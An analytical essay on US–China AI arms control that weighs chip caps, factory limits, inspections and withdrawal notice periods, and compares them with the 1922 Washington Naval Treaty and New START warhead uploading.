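If an agreement scrapped the chips but spared the factories, China would trade a known disadvantage for one it could only estimate. Today each government can roughly count the other's chips and test its models. With the chips gone, the balance would depend on the condition of the factories, the consent of allied governments and how many trained people returned to work. By the earlier estimates, the United States would be 9 to 40 months ahead of China on a large training run, compared with about seven months in model quality now. If an American official told Congress that the agreement was safe because the United States would win any new race, Beijing would also learn that the official expected China to lose.

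China would have the most to fear from the depth of limits that suits the United States best. It would do better if the agreement left both sides enough chips to restart quickly, or if it also limited chip factories.

The Acheson–Lilienthal plan would have removed such an imbalance by spreading the dangerous nuclear plants across several countries. The equivalent for AI would be to help China build advanced chip plants before anyone scrapped any chips. Congress seems very unlikely to agree to that.

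### Does the American lead help or hinder a deal?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that limits would hurt the United States more than China. In their view, China gains if everyone slows down because it is behind in both models and hardware. They also expect China to cheat. The rule of law would hold American companies to a treaty, they argue, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese firms ignored it. They want Washington to cut off China's access to chips, chipmaking tools, cloud computing and talent instead of seeking an agreement.

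Dodge and Hochberg are right that a halt to training would help China catch up. If the frontier stands still and China is allowed to reach it, the American lead in models disappears. Scher and colleagues, who want a halt, list the loss of the US technological lead among its drawbacks. But Dodge and Hochberg consider only who gains while an agreement holds. If the chips were scrapped and the agreement then collapsed, the United States would probably have a longer lead than it has now.

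Dodge and Hochberg's prediction of cheating is a more serious objection, because a fast rebuilder still has to notice that it needs to rebuild. They think inspections cannot work, since the same model can write a legal brief and a phishing campaign, and since inspectors cannot usefully count computing hours or engineering talent. (They disclose that the AI model Claude largely wrote this part of their article.) This is a good objection to limits on how people use models, but it is less convincing against limits on chips and chip plants, which they want the government to control through export rules. They describe smugglers in Singapore and Chinese firms seeking restricted chips through cloud services. Such leaks would weaken a treaty, but they also weaken export controls.

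Other Americans see the lead as the reason China might sign. Plan A depends on this. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the scenario, says that China is losing the race and that "an enforced tie would be in their favor". If so, export controls give the United States leverage, because the surer China is of losing an unrestricted race, the more it should be willing to concede to end it. The American laboratory Anthropic also wants to preserve the lead and urges the United States not to make it easier for China to catch up. That policy would fit a later negotiation or an open-ended race equally well.

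The leverage argument depends on China caring about the race the United States is winning. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, doubts that it does. China leads in electric cars, batteries, industrial robots, older types of chips and electricity generation, and a country that confident may not accept one of the most invasive agreements in history just because its models are eight months behind. Chan told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through manufacturing, health care and government, and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, China expects to need ten years to catch up in chip production and accepts that its models may lag until then.

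In reply to the critique, one of Plan A's authors said that the side falling behind generally has more reason to want a deal. He conceded that China would lose interest if it caught up, but said the United States might gain some. This defence is awkward because it suggests that each country will want a deal most when the other wants it least. Both could still want one at the same time if they feared the technology more than they feared each other, but then the size of the American lead would matter less than the leverage argument assumes.

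Leverage also works only if Washington is willing to give it up in exchange for an agreement. Export controls might persuade China to negotiate, but China would expect the agreement to relax them.

### Equal rights and access to chips

In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government called for all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI. It also opposed technological monopolies and unilateral measures that disrupt the supply chain, which is how it describes American export controls. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, along with a plan for international cooperation and technology sharing. Dodge and Hochberg see this as an attempt to speed the flow of technology to China while slowing the leader down.

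Chinese officials have been more specific about nuclear weapons. In 2020 Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the foreign ministry, said China would gladly join nuclear talks with the United States and Russia if the Americans cut their arsenal to China's level, though he did not expect them to. If Beijing took the same line on AI, it would ask for equal numbers of chips and reject any ratio that preserved the American advantage. It would probably also ask for access to foreign chips and chipmaking machines. But these are general principles, and a government's opening position is a poor guide to what it would finally accept.

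### Equal chips, unequal speed

Equal numbers of chips would not necessarily give the two countries equal rebuilding times. Suppose a state keeps *S* chips, and new ones start arriving after *D* months at a rate of *r* a month. From then on, the computation it has accumulated after *t* months is:

*S* × *t* + ½*r*(*t* − *D*)²

The table below applies this to the larger training run used earlier, 5 × 10^27 operations, or 4.75 million H100-months. New chips arrive after 7 months in both countries. American output is 1.9 million H100-equivalents a month, and Chinese output is 42,000, which is what Huawei can make with Chinese memory. Both countries can use all their chips together and need no time to prepare. These assumptions are generous, especially for China, but they make the effect of the cap easier to see.

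| Rule | US keeps | China keeps | US finishes, in months | China finishes, in months | American lead, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cut | 13 million | 1.8 million | 0.4 | 2.6 | 2 |
| Each scraps 90% | 1.3 million | 180,000 | 3.7 | 16.3 | 13 |
| High equal cap | 700,000 | 700,000 | 6.8 | 6.8 | none |
| Medium equal cap | 200,000 | 200,000 | 8.8 | 15.7 | 7 |
| Low equal cap | 50,000 | 50,000 | 9.1 | 20.3 | 11 |
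| Each scraps everything | 0 | 0 | 9.2 | 22.0 | 13 |
| Equal times | 50,000 | 510,000 | 9.1 | 9.1 | none |

An equal cap gives equal times only if the chips that each side keeps can finish the run before the first new ones arrive:

smallest cap that gives equal times = computation needed ÷ restart delay

Here that is 4.75 million divided by 7, or about 680,000 chips. For a run a tenth as large, it would be 68,000. Below this level the factories start to matter, and the American lead grows as the cap falls. With a cap of 50,000 chips each, the lead would be between 8 and 23 months, depending on how much of Huawei's output China could use for training.

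A cap of around 700,000 chips might appeal to both governments. The United States would scrap about 95 per cent of its chips and China about 60 per cent, so Beijing could claim that the Americans had come down to its level. Washington would give up its advantage in the first training run, but from the seventh month of rebuilding its suppliers would add more than twice the cap every month, so it would still be protected in a long race. China would still have reason to worry about a long race, but it would not start behind.

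A ratio that preserved the present balance would suit China much less, though there is a precedent in the 5:5:3 ratio set for American, British and Japanese battleships in 1922. If both countries scrapped the same percentage of their chips in stages, China's delay behind the United States would grow from about 2 months to about 13 by the time 90 per cent of the chips were gone, so Beijing would have good reason to stop halfway. China would be safer if the United States first cut its stock to 1.8 million chips and both countries then cut together to about 700,000, since on these assumptions China would not fall behind at any stage.

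A cap on national totals would also not account for how each country used its chips. In an earlier scenario, AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* explained why five times as much computing power might give the United States a lead of only three to six months. American chips were divided among many companies, and Google had only about 15 per cent of the world's advanced computing power, while China could concentrate its chips in one national project. Under an equal cap, the country that pooled its chips better would be faster. Smuggled chips would be an even bigger problem, because the median estimate is that there are 660,000 of them, nearly enough to double what China could use under a cap of 700,000.

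### Limits on factories

If negotiators wanted to set a limit below 680,000 chips and still keep the two countries equally fast at rebuilding, they would have to treat the countries unequally in some other way. They could let China keep ten times as many chips as the United States, as in the last row of the table, but any American president would find that hard to defend.

They could limit the factories instead. With 50,000 chips on each side, American production capacity would have to fall to about 73,000 H100-equivalents a month to reduce the lead to three months, and to 42,000 to remove it. That is between 2 and 4 per cent of Nvidia's present output. A cap on output alone would not be enough, because a plant that runs at 2 per cent of capacity under an agreement can run at full capacity once the agreement ends. Inspectors would have to see the machines removed. Most of the machines are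 in Taiwan, where the same industry makes chips for phones, cars and ordinary computers.

Slowing the restart might be more practical. An agreement could, for example, put the machines that package AI chips in another country's custody. This would have to lengthen the wait for the first new American chips from 7 months to about 18 to cancel the 11-month American lead at 50,000 chips each. The United States would then depend on the custodian, and China would have an incentive to pressure the custodian.

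All these measures would work by removing the speed advantage that was supposed to make deep cuts safe for the United States. If both sides could rebuild equally fast, Washington would need inspections as good as Beijing's to feel equally secure. The insurance argument can persuade the faster side to accept deep cuts, but the slower side gains nothing from it unless the faster side also gives up some of its speed.

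### What inspectors would have to see

Inspectors could verify an agreement on equal holdings by counting chips, but for an agreement on equal speed they would have to estimate how fast a country could make more. They would need to know about spare parts, stocks of memory, the share of working dies from each wafer and plans for a restart. Much of this information would also help someone planning to sabotage the factories.

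Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that arms inspections have to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that they threaten its security. Often no arrangement does both, so states keep arming even though an agreement would save them money. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this in cases as different as Iraq after the Gulf War and the superpowers during the Cold War.

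Both countries would have something to hide. Suppose Chinese chip plants depended on a few imported parts that nobody in China could replace. Inspectors who reported this would show Washington that it could win a race and how to win it faster. American officials would have the same worry about their own restart plans. The slower side might refuse inspection of its latent base to hide its weakness, even if it did not intend to cheat.

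Scher and colleagues try to limit the exposure. Sensitive sites would have more automated monitoring and fewer visits by foreign inspectors, and no inspector could take data out of a training facility. This would help with counting chips and checking how they are used. It would be less useful for judging how fast a factory could expand, because the information needed to judge that would also reveal the factory's weak points.

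### Notice periods and end dates

A notice period can reduce the faster side's advantage, without anyone having to measure it, if the country that leaves has to wait while the other may start at once. If both countries remained bound during the notice period and then started together, the order in which they finished would not change. Finke recommends four months' notice. With 50,000 chips each, the table gives the United States a lead of about 11 months. If the United States left, four months' notice would cut this lead to about 7 months, and twelve months' notice would cancel it.

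If China left under the same rule with twelve months' notice, it would finish in month 32 and the United States in month 9. The United States would lose its speed advantage only if it was the first to leave the agreement. This may be the reassurance that requires the least sacrifice from Washington, since it would lose no chips or factories. It would also be the easiest to break, because a government that feared for its security in a crisis might not wait a year.

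Finke's survey of older treaties includes a withdrawal rule from the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear power has signed. A state that has given its twelve months' notice of withdrawal remains bound for as long as it is party to an armed conflict. In a crisis over Taiwan, a similar clause would forbid a restart when both sides were most tempted by one, though they could also be least likely to obey it then.

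The end date matters as much as the notice period. Finke proposes a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on these conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Finke warns that companies expecting a fixed limit to expire would use the time before then to prepare. A known end date would therefore set the start of a race that the slower side expects to lose. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement with no end date that can be amended only if the United States and China both consent. That would suit whichever country expected to be slower, because it could block a joint restart, though it could not stop the other from withdrawing.

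### The right to rebuild in two proposals

Plan A and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would both end the American lead in models but leave the United States with more chips than China, so neither would give the two countries equal rebuilding times.

The draft treaty applies the same limits on training to everyone and makes the United States and China the first members of an executive council, each with a veto. It sets no national quotas for chips. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another for use in monitored data centres, so China would get much of the chip access it wants. But every transfer of chipmaking equipment would need the council's consent, and the council would weigh the risk that the buyer might divert the machines or later withdraw from the treaty. Washington could use its veto to stop SMIC from buying better lithography machines, and Beijing could use its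 own to stop TSMC from equipping another plant in Arizona. The rule would therefore preserve both China's weakness in chip production and America's dependence on Taiwan.

The council could also cap the number of AI chips made each year, allowing enough to replace old ones and expand a little. Scher and colleagues intend this to prevent a fast breakout. The cap would limit the growth of chip stocks, but existing plants would still have idle capacity unless the council dealt with that separately.

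A country that left the treaty would lose the right to rebuild. During its twelve months of notice, it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and the advanced chipmaking machines on its territory. If it later tried to build dangerous AI, other members could sabotage or attack the project. Formally, these terms are harder on China, whose chip plants are at home, than on the United States, whose suppliers are mostly abroad. Those suppliers, however, could not normally sell to a country that had left. But neither government would be likely to surrender its machines just because a treaty required it. Scher and colleagues cite North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions. They mention stronger options that their draft leaves out, such as switches that would let each country permanently shut off the other's chips.

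The AI Futures Project's Plan A caps AI capability, and from the early 2030s both countries raise the cap at the same time and rate. The planners expect to find 98.5 per cent of existing chips and estimate that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If they are right, neither country needs to rebuild very quickly to protect itself against secret cheating, and the difference in their rebuilding speeds matters mainly if one openly leaves the agreement.

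Against that, Plan A relies on mutually assured compute destruction, which *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes as a way to keep AI progress reversible. Each country could destroy the other's data centres but would lose its own in return. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that vulnerable data centres might encourage seizure, sabotage or a first strike during a false alarm. The critique of Plan A mentioned earlier adds that China might come out ahead if its economy depended less on AI chips, and that American leaders could foresee this. Even if both countries lost their data centres, they would recover unequally, and each government would judge the threat by what it expected to happen afterwards.

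Rebuilding speed could also affect everyday disputes. In one episode of the scenario, the two presidents disagree about whether to allow a new training method, and they settle it by bargaining and threats because the agreement has no other procedure. A country that expected to win a new race could more easily threaten to walk away. It might get its way on many smaller questions without ever restarting the race.

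Keeping the two latent bases close together would take more than limits on AI. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of one AI-driven economy growing by 150 per cent a year and another by 100 per cent. If they started equal, the first would be about nine times as large as the second after ten years. Plan A deals with this by confining AI-assisted growth to special zones that both countries monitor. Few governments would accept foreign supervision of their economic growth, but without it a balance negotiated at the start might not last.

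### Smaller steps

The two governments' actual agreements have been much narrower. In 2024, for example, they agreed to restrict AI's control over nuclear weapons systems. Scher and colleagues sketch a path from steps like this to a full treaty. It starts with a joint declaration on responsible AI and a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. Next come secure lines between officials, advance notice of major training runs and a confidential yearly exchange of information about the most powerful systems, including the location and capacity of the data centres that run them. Limits on training and chips follow only after these measures.

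This order is normal in arms control, but it means the slower side must reveal its position before it gets any protection. China might prefer to start with steps that don't require it to reveal secrets, such as a rule that whoever leaves the agreement must wait, or an American offer to sell chips for monitored data centres. The United States could make that offer fairly safely, since it could stop further deliveries if China cheated and would still have the suppliers that made the chips.

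## What happened when states with unequal rebuilding capacity limited arms?

Negotiators argued about rebuilding capacity in two earlier sets of arms talks. At Washington in 1921–22, the United States, Britain and Japan limited their battleships. Japan accepted a smaller fleet because its chief delegate expected Japan to lose a building race, but twelve years later it gave notice that it would leave the treaty, and it then joined such a race. From 1991 onwards, the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, cut their long-range nuclear weapons but disagreed about the warheads each side kept in storage. Rebuilding capacity influenced what each side complained about, but the war in Ukraine and the growth of China's arsenal did more to end the limits.

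### What the United States offered to scrap

By 1921 the three naval powers were competing to build capital ships, large armoured warships such as battleships and battlecruisers. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* recounts that President Woodrow Wilson had called for "incomparably the greatest navy in the world", and a 1916 law authorised sixteen new American capital ships. Japan planned to have sixteen modern ones by the late 1920s.

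Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the conference by offering to scrap 30 American capital ships, about 846,000 tons. Half were old, and the other 15 were still under construction, with more than $330 million already spent on them. Congress was tired of paying for the unfinished ships, so Hughes may have been giving up less than the tonnage suggests. He asked Britain and Japan to scrap about a million tons between them. He also proposed a ten-year halt to building and a ratio of 5:5:3 for American, British and Japanese capital ships, according to *The US-Japan War Talks as seen in official documents*, an exhibition by JACAR, a Japanese government archive.

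The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan 315,000. Once it came into force, each navy had six months to make its surplus ships unfit for war and eighteen to finish scrapping them. Shipyards, steelworks and gun factories stayed open. The treaty's main restriction on rebuilding was Article XIV, which forbade navies to prepare merchant ships in peacetime for conversion into warships, apart from strengthening their decks for guns of up to six inches. An AI agreement that scrapped chips but spared the factories would likewise leave each side with its capacity to rebuild.

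### Two admirals on American industry

Japan's chief delegate was its navy minister, Admiral Kato Tomosaburo. His main naval adviser was Vice-Admiral Kato Kanji, who was not related to him. Both men thought that American industry could outbuild Japan's, but they drew opposite conclusions.

Kato Tomosaburo believed that Japan could not win a naval building race and should therefore prevent one. The navy already took almost a third of the national budget. In a message to Tokyo during the Washington Naval Conference, he reasoned that a modern war needed money and only the United States could lend Japan enough of it, so Japan had to avoid fighting the Americans. He could accept an inferior ratio because an open race would produce a worse one. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* adds that he saw limits on Japan's fleet as something to give in exchange for a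 smaller, less threatening American fleet.

Kato Kanji held that American industry made an inferior ratio unsafe for Japan. A rich country could keep a modest fleet in peacetime and build more ships once war looked likely, while a poorer one would have to fight with what it already had. He wanted equality in principle, but Japanese naval planners insisted on at least 70 per cent of American strength because they assumed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific would need to be about one and a half times as strong as the defender. At 70 per cent, the American fleet would be 1.43 times as large as Japan's, slightly too small to attack. At 60 per cent, it would be 1.67 times as large. According to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopaedia of the First World War, the American navy made much the same assessment, which is why the American delegation insisted on 60 per cent.

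Kato Tomosaburo overruled his officers and accepted 60 per cent. In return he obtained Article XIX, which barred the United States from further fortifying Guam and the Philippines, its island bases nearest to Japan. Without strong bases there, an American fleet would have had to fight thousands of miles from its repair yards. The article compensated Japan by reducing what the United States could do near Japan with the ships it had, though it did not slow American shipyards. None of the AI proposals discussed earlier offers the slower side anything similar.

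The United States also had an advantage in the bargaining because its codebreakers were reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams. Hughes therefore knew that Japan would settle for 60 per cent if it got a freeze on fortifications. In Fearon's terms, Japan no longer had private information about the least it would accept.

Rebuilding speed explains Japan's acceptance well. It is hard to separate from money, since Japan would have built more slowly mainly because it was poorer. But Kato Tomosaburo thought Japan would spend the money and still fall further behind, so saving money was not his only motive.

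### Why Japan left

While the treaty lasted, the United States made little use of its industrial advantage. It started no new battleships, and in the 1920s it was slow to build cruisers, smaller warships whose total number the treaty did not limit. Japan and Italy both built cruisers that exceeded the limit of 10,000 tons per ship. This was the first significant cheating, but it was too small to change the balance between the fleets.

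Another treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Kato Kanji, by then chief of Japan's Naval General Staff, fought it and resigned. Over the next four years his allies forced many of the treaties' supporters out of senior posts. Meanwhile, the army had seized Manchuria and Japan had left the League of Nations. In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice the Washington treaty required. Its delegates then demanded an equal upper limit for all three navies, and walked out of a second London conference on 15 January 1936. According to a U.S. Naval Institute account, the walkout did not much worry American and British leaders because they were so sure they would win a new race.

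Japan still could not build faster than the United States, so its planners hoped to make up for smaller numbers with better ships. In 1934, before Japan gave notice, they began designing the *Yamato*, a battleship with 18-inch guns. They reasoned that American battleships, which had to fit through the Panama Canal, would be too small to carry guns that large. The navy began building the ship in November 1937 and hid it so well that American intelligence did not learn the true size of its guns during the war.

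If Kato Tomosaburo was right, the 5:5:3 ratio gave Japan a larger share than it could have won in a race. In Gan's model, terms that favor the weaker side make the stronger side harder to deter, but in this case Japan left and the United States did not build all the ships it was allowed. One case cannot refute the model, which concerns secret breakouts rather than withdrawal by notice. Still, it suggests that a bargain on good terms will not last if the people who judged it good lose power.

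Ambition and navy politics explain Japan's exit better than rebuilding speed does. American industry had been just as threatening in 1922, and the Depression had since left much of it idle. But Japan now wanted to dominate China, and the officers who shared Kato Kanji's view had taken charge. His argument about American industry still mattered, because it gave them a security reason to demand equality.

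### The American build-up and the timing of Pearl Harbor

The United States was slow to rebuild at first. It laid down its first new battleship in October 1937, almost fourteen years after finishing the last one. Shipbuilding skills and shipyards had declined in the meantime. Cramp, a large shipyard in Philadelphia, had closed in 1927. The navy paid to reopen it in 1940, but the yard's first new cruiser did not enter service until the end of 1943.

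Congress approved large sums only after Germany had defeated France. In July 1940 it passed the Two-Ocean Navy Act, which authorised about 1.3 million tons of new warships, enough to enlarge the fleet by some 70 per cent. The *Essex*, the first of a new class of aircraft carriers, took 20 months to build and entered service on the last day of 1942, 29 months after the act. By the time Japan surrendered, the United States had commissioned 17 carriers of this class.

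Japanese naval planners saw this coming. They expected the balance to change as follows:

| End of year | Japanese fleet as a share of the American fleet |
|---|---|
| 1941 | about 70% |
| 1942 | 65% |
| 1943 | 50% |
| 1944 | 30% |

Japan would thus briefly have the 70 per cent that Kato Kanji had demanded at Washington, then lose it for good. This is close to the large, rapid loss of power that leads to war in Powell's model.

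Records of the government's 1941 meetings show that its leaders thought in these terms. In September the chief of the Naval General Staff, Nagano Osami, said that Japan was getting weaker while its enemies were getting stronger, and that its chance of winning would disappear with time. At a conference with the emperor in November, Prime Minister Tojo Hideki warned that Japan would have no oil for military use in two years, and mentioned the expansion of the American fleet.

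Oil was the more urgent problem. In July 1941 Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, and the United States froze Japan's assets, which soon ended American oil sales. Japan's leaders had known about the Two-Ocean Navy Act for a year without going to war over it. If the oil had kept flowing, they might well have gone on negotiating. The American build-up better explains why they chose December 1941 over a later date, because it persuaded them that waiting would make the war harder to win. That effect is hard to measure, since the shrinking oil stock also gave them a reason not to wait.

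The war with Japan therefore offers limited support for the fear that a state that rebuilds more slowly will strike before it falls behind. Japan did attack when its fleet was strongest relative to the US fleet, but the dispute was over China, South-East Asia and oil, and the treaty had ended five years earlier.

### Uploading stored warheads

A long-range nuclear missile can carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target. A government can reduce its deployed warheads by removing some from its missiles and storing them. Putting them back, which is called uploading, is much quicker than building new missiles or warheads.

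New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also capped deployed and non-deployed launchers at a combined 800, partly to make a sudden expansion harder. It did not limit warheads in storage. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates how many more warheads each side could deploy now that the treaty has expired. The times in the table also draw on *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026).

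| Where the warheads would go | United States | Russia | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | up to 400 more | about 400 more | up to several years |
| Submarines | 400–500 more, or 800–900 at full load | 200–300 more | many months |
| Bombers | up to 800 in total | hundreds in total | hours to weeks |

The United States is unlikely to reach the high figure for its submarines. If every missile carried its full eight warheads, commanders could no longer choose to fire a missile with only a few. Each submarine would also have to return to port for loading. Bombers would be the quickest to load, because their bombs and cruise missiles are mostly at the bases already, but keeping live weapons on aircraft would raise the risk of accidents and terrorist attacks.

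Overall, the United States can upload more warheads than Russia. The maximum loads calculated in Korda (2023), *If Arms Control Collapses, US and Russian Strategic Nuclear Arsenals Could Double*, add up to about 3,570 American and 2,630 Russian strategic warheads. *Life after New START* gives a similar American total of about 3,500. For Russia, Kristensen and Korda's team mentions a possible increase of up to 60 per cent, a figure from the 2023 calculation. It now looks high because the team counts about 1,796 deployed Russian strategic warheads and 810 in storage, enough for an increase of 45 per cent unless Russia makes new warheads or reuses retired ones. By contrast, the team's *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts the American stockpile at about 3,700 warheads, of which only 1,770 are deployed.

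### Russian objections

Washington and Moscow had long disagreed about the difference in upload capacity. START I, signed in 1991, allowed each side to count at most 1,250 warheads as removed from its missiles. A side that took more than two warheads off a type of missile also had to destroy the platforms that had held them and fit new ones. These rules slowed reloading, and an AI agreement might remove chip-packaging machines to slow rebuilding in a similar way. In talks on the 2002 Moscow Treaty, Russian negotiators wanted the removed warheads destroyed, but the American government insisted on keeping them as a hedge. New START had no such rules either. *FACTBOX*, from the Russian state news agency TASS, still highlights the "breakout potential" that New START left uncounted.

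Moscow also objected that the United States met the limits partly by converting launchers so that they could no longer carry nuclear weapons, rather than destroying them. Sputnik, another Russian state outlet, reports in *The New START Treaty* (2026) that Moscow rejected the conversion of 56 submarine launch tubes and 41 B-52H bombers and considered the United States 101 delivery vehicles over the limit. The objection has some force for the tubes, since the United States has now set aside money to reopen them. In July 2026 Russia's envoy to the United Nations in Geneva went further and blamed the end of the treaty on Washington's readiness to use its "breakaway nuclear capability" (Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (2026)), though this claim is not evidence of American motives.

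Russia accepted New START despite the difference. In 2010 its Soviet-era missiles were ageing and its forces were shrinking anyway, so it gave up little by accepting the limits, which also gave it formal equality with the United States. Like Japan in 1922, it could expect to do worse in an arms race without limits, at least at first.

### Who could make new warheads faster

Russia probably has the advantage in warhead production. The United States stopped large-scale production of plutonium pits, the cores of its warheads, in 1989, when it halted work at its Rocky Flats plant in Colorado. Russia kept its production lines open, partly because its warheads had shorter service lives and needed more frequent replacement. Its yearly output is secret, so the size of its advantage is uncertain.

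The American effort to restart production is going slowly. The Heritage Foundation (2026) says new warheads are years behind schedule. *Nuclear Arsenal of the United States*, an online reference page, reports that the Los Alamos laboratory made its first pit for the stockpile in October 2024 and is still far from its target of 30 a year. At 30 a year, making 800 new pits would take about 27 years, whereas loading 800 stored weapons onto American bombers might take days or weeks. The United States also has thousands of old pits, and reusing some would shorten the wait.

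So which country rebuilds faster depends on how large an arsenal it wants. The United States would probably add the first thousand or so extra warheads faster. In a race lasting ten or twenty years, Russia's factories could matter more, though Russia would also have to pay for new missiles. In the AI estimates, the leader similarly changed as limits deepened.

The American upload advantage is also shrinking. Howard (2026), in *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries*, writes that the 14 current missile submarines have 20 working launch tubes each, or 280 in all. The 12 submarines due to replace them will have 192, a drop of almost a third. American planners who expected to need more warheads would therefore have some reason to upload them while the old submarines were still in service.

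### Since New START expired

New START expired on 5 February 2026, and nobody renewed its limits. President Putin had offered in September 2025 to keep to the central limits for one more year, without inspections, but the United States rejected the offer. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*, Russian officials said they would still observe the limits. Putin is due to reconsider in 2027.

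The United States has prepared to expand but, as far as is publicly known, has not uploaded warheads on a large scale. Congress provided $62 million, available from March 2026, to reopen the four closed launch tubes on each submarine. In October, Howard still described them as closed. According to the online page that reports pit production, the Air Force tested a Minuteman III missile with two warhead-carrying vehicles in March, for the first time in years. This needs confirmation from better sources.

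Russia seems to have done no more. Kristensen and colleagues estimated in the spring that it was still below the old limits. But these estimates will become less reliable, because Russia stopped giving the United States data on its forces in 2023 and inspections had ended earlier. Russia could carry out a modest upload without outside analysts noticing.

Arms-control talks have not started. On 19 November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they announced no negotiations (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)). China refuses three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two. Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) proposes a freeze on the size of all the major nuclear forces,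 including a pledge not to add warheads to existing missiles and bombers. That pledge would directly ban uploading, but someone would still have to check the missiles.

### Why the nuclear limits ended

Russia was the first to stop carrying out New START. It closed its bases to inspectors in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, blaming American support for Ukraine. The United States withheld its data in response. American officials later judged that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit at times in 2024, but were confident that it had not exceeded it by much.

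Schneider (2026), in *No Extension of the New START Treaty?*, defends the American decision to let the limits lapse. He argues that Russia has broken many treaties, and that without inspections it could cheat again while the United States kept to the rules. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms-control official, justified the decision more on the grounds that the treaty did not cover Russia's short-range nuclear weapons or China's growing arsenal (Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026)).

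The difference in upload capacity is consistent with some of these events. Russia, which could add fewer warheads quickly, offered to keep the numerical limits, and the United States, which could add more, declined. But the difference does not explain why Russia stopped inspections over Ukraine, or why the limits became unpopular in Washington just as China was expanding its arsenal. If the United States had ended the treaty to exploit its advantage, it would probably also have moved faster to add warheads since then. Politics explains the timing better, though rebuilding speed may have affected how comfortable each government was with the outcome.

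Uploading warheads quickly would also gain either side little. Knox (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits?*, warns that the two countries could deploy hundreds of extra warheads within weeks and double their deployed forces within a few years. This would be dangerous and expensive but would not disarm the other side. An official American study from 2012, quoted by Korda, found that Russia could gain no significant military advantage even by breaking out of New START, mainly because some American missile submarines are always hidden at sea. Neither government therefore needed to deploy its first few hundred extra warheads before the other did.

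### How ships and warheads differ from AI

When Japan gave two years' notice in 1934 that it would leave the naval treaty, the United States could respond late because warships took years to build. A new American battleship needed more than three years from the laying of the keel. By the earlier estimates, a state that kept its chips might finish a frontier training run within a few months of deciding to restart. A rival that waited as long as the United States did after 1936 might have no time to catch up.

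Ships were also easy to count because foreign attachés could see the hulls in shipyards, although a ship's size and weapons were easier to hide than the ship itself, as with the *Yamato*. Warheads are harder to count because they sit inside missiles, so New START relied on inspectors. Hidden AI chips and copied models would be even harder to find.

Owning a battleship or a warhead does not help a state build the next one. Japan's early start with the *Yamato* therefore did not speed up its later ships, while American yards kept adding to the fleet. If AI took over AI research, however, an early lead might grow instead of fading. The ability to rebuild faster would then be less reassuring than American shipyards were to American leaders in 1936, because a faster rebuilder could not be sure of overtaking a rival that had started first.

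The American advantage in 1940 was also domestic, since American yards built the carriers largely from American steel. Japan had no practical way to stop them, whereas the chip factories in Taiwan are far more exposed.
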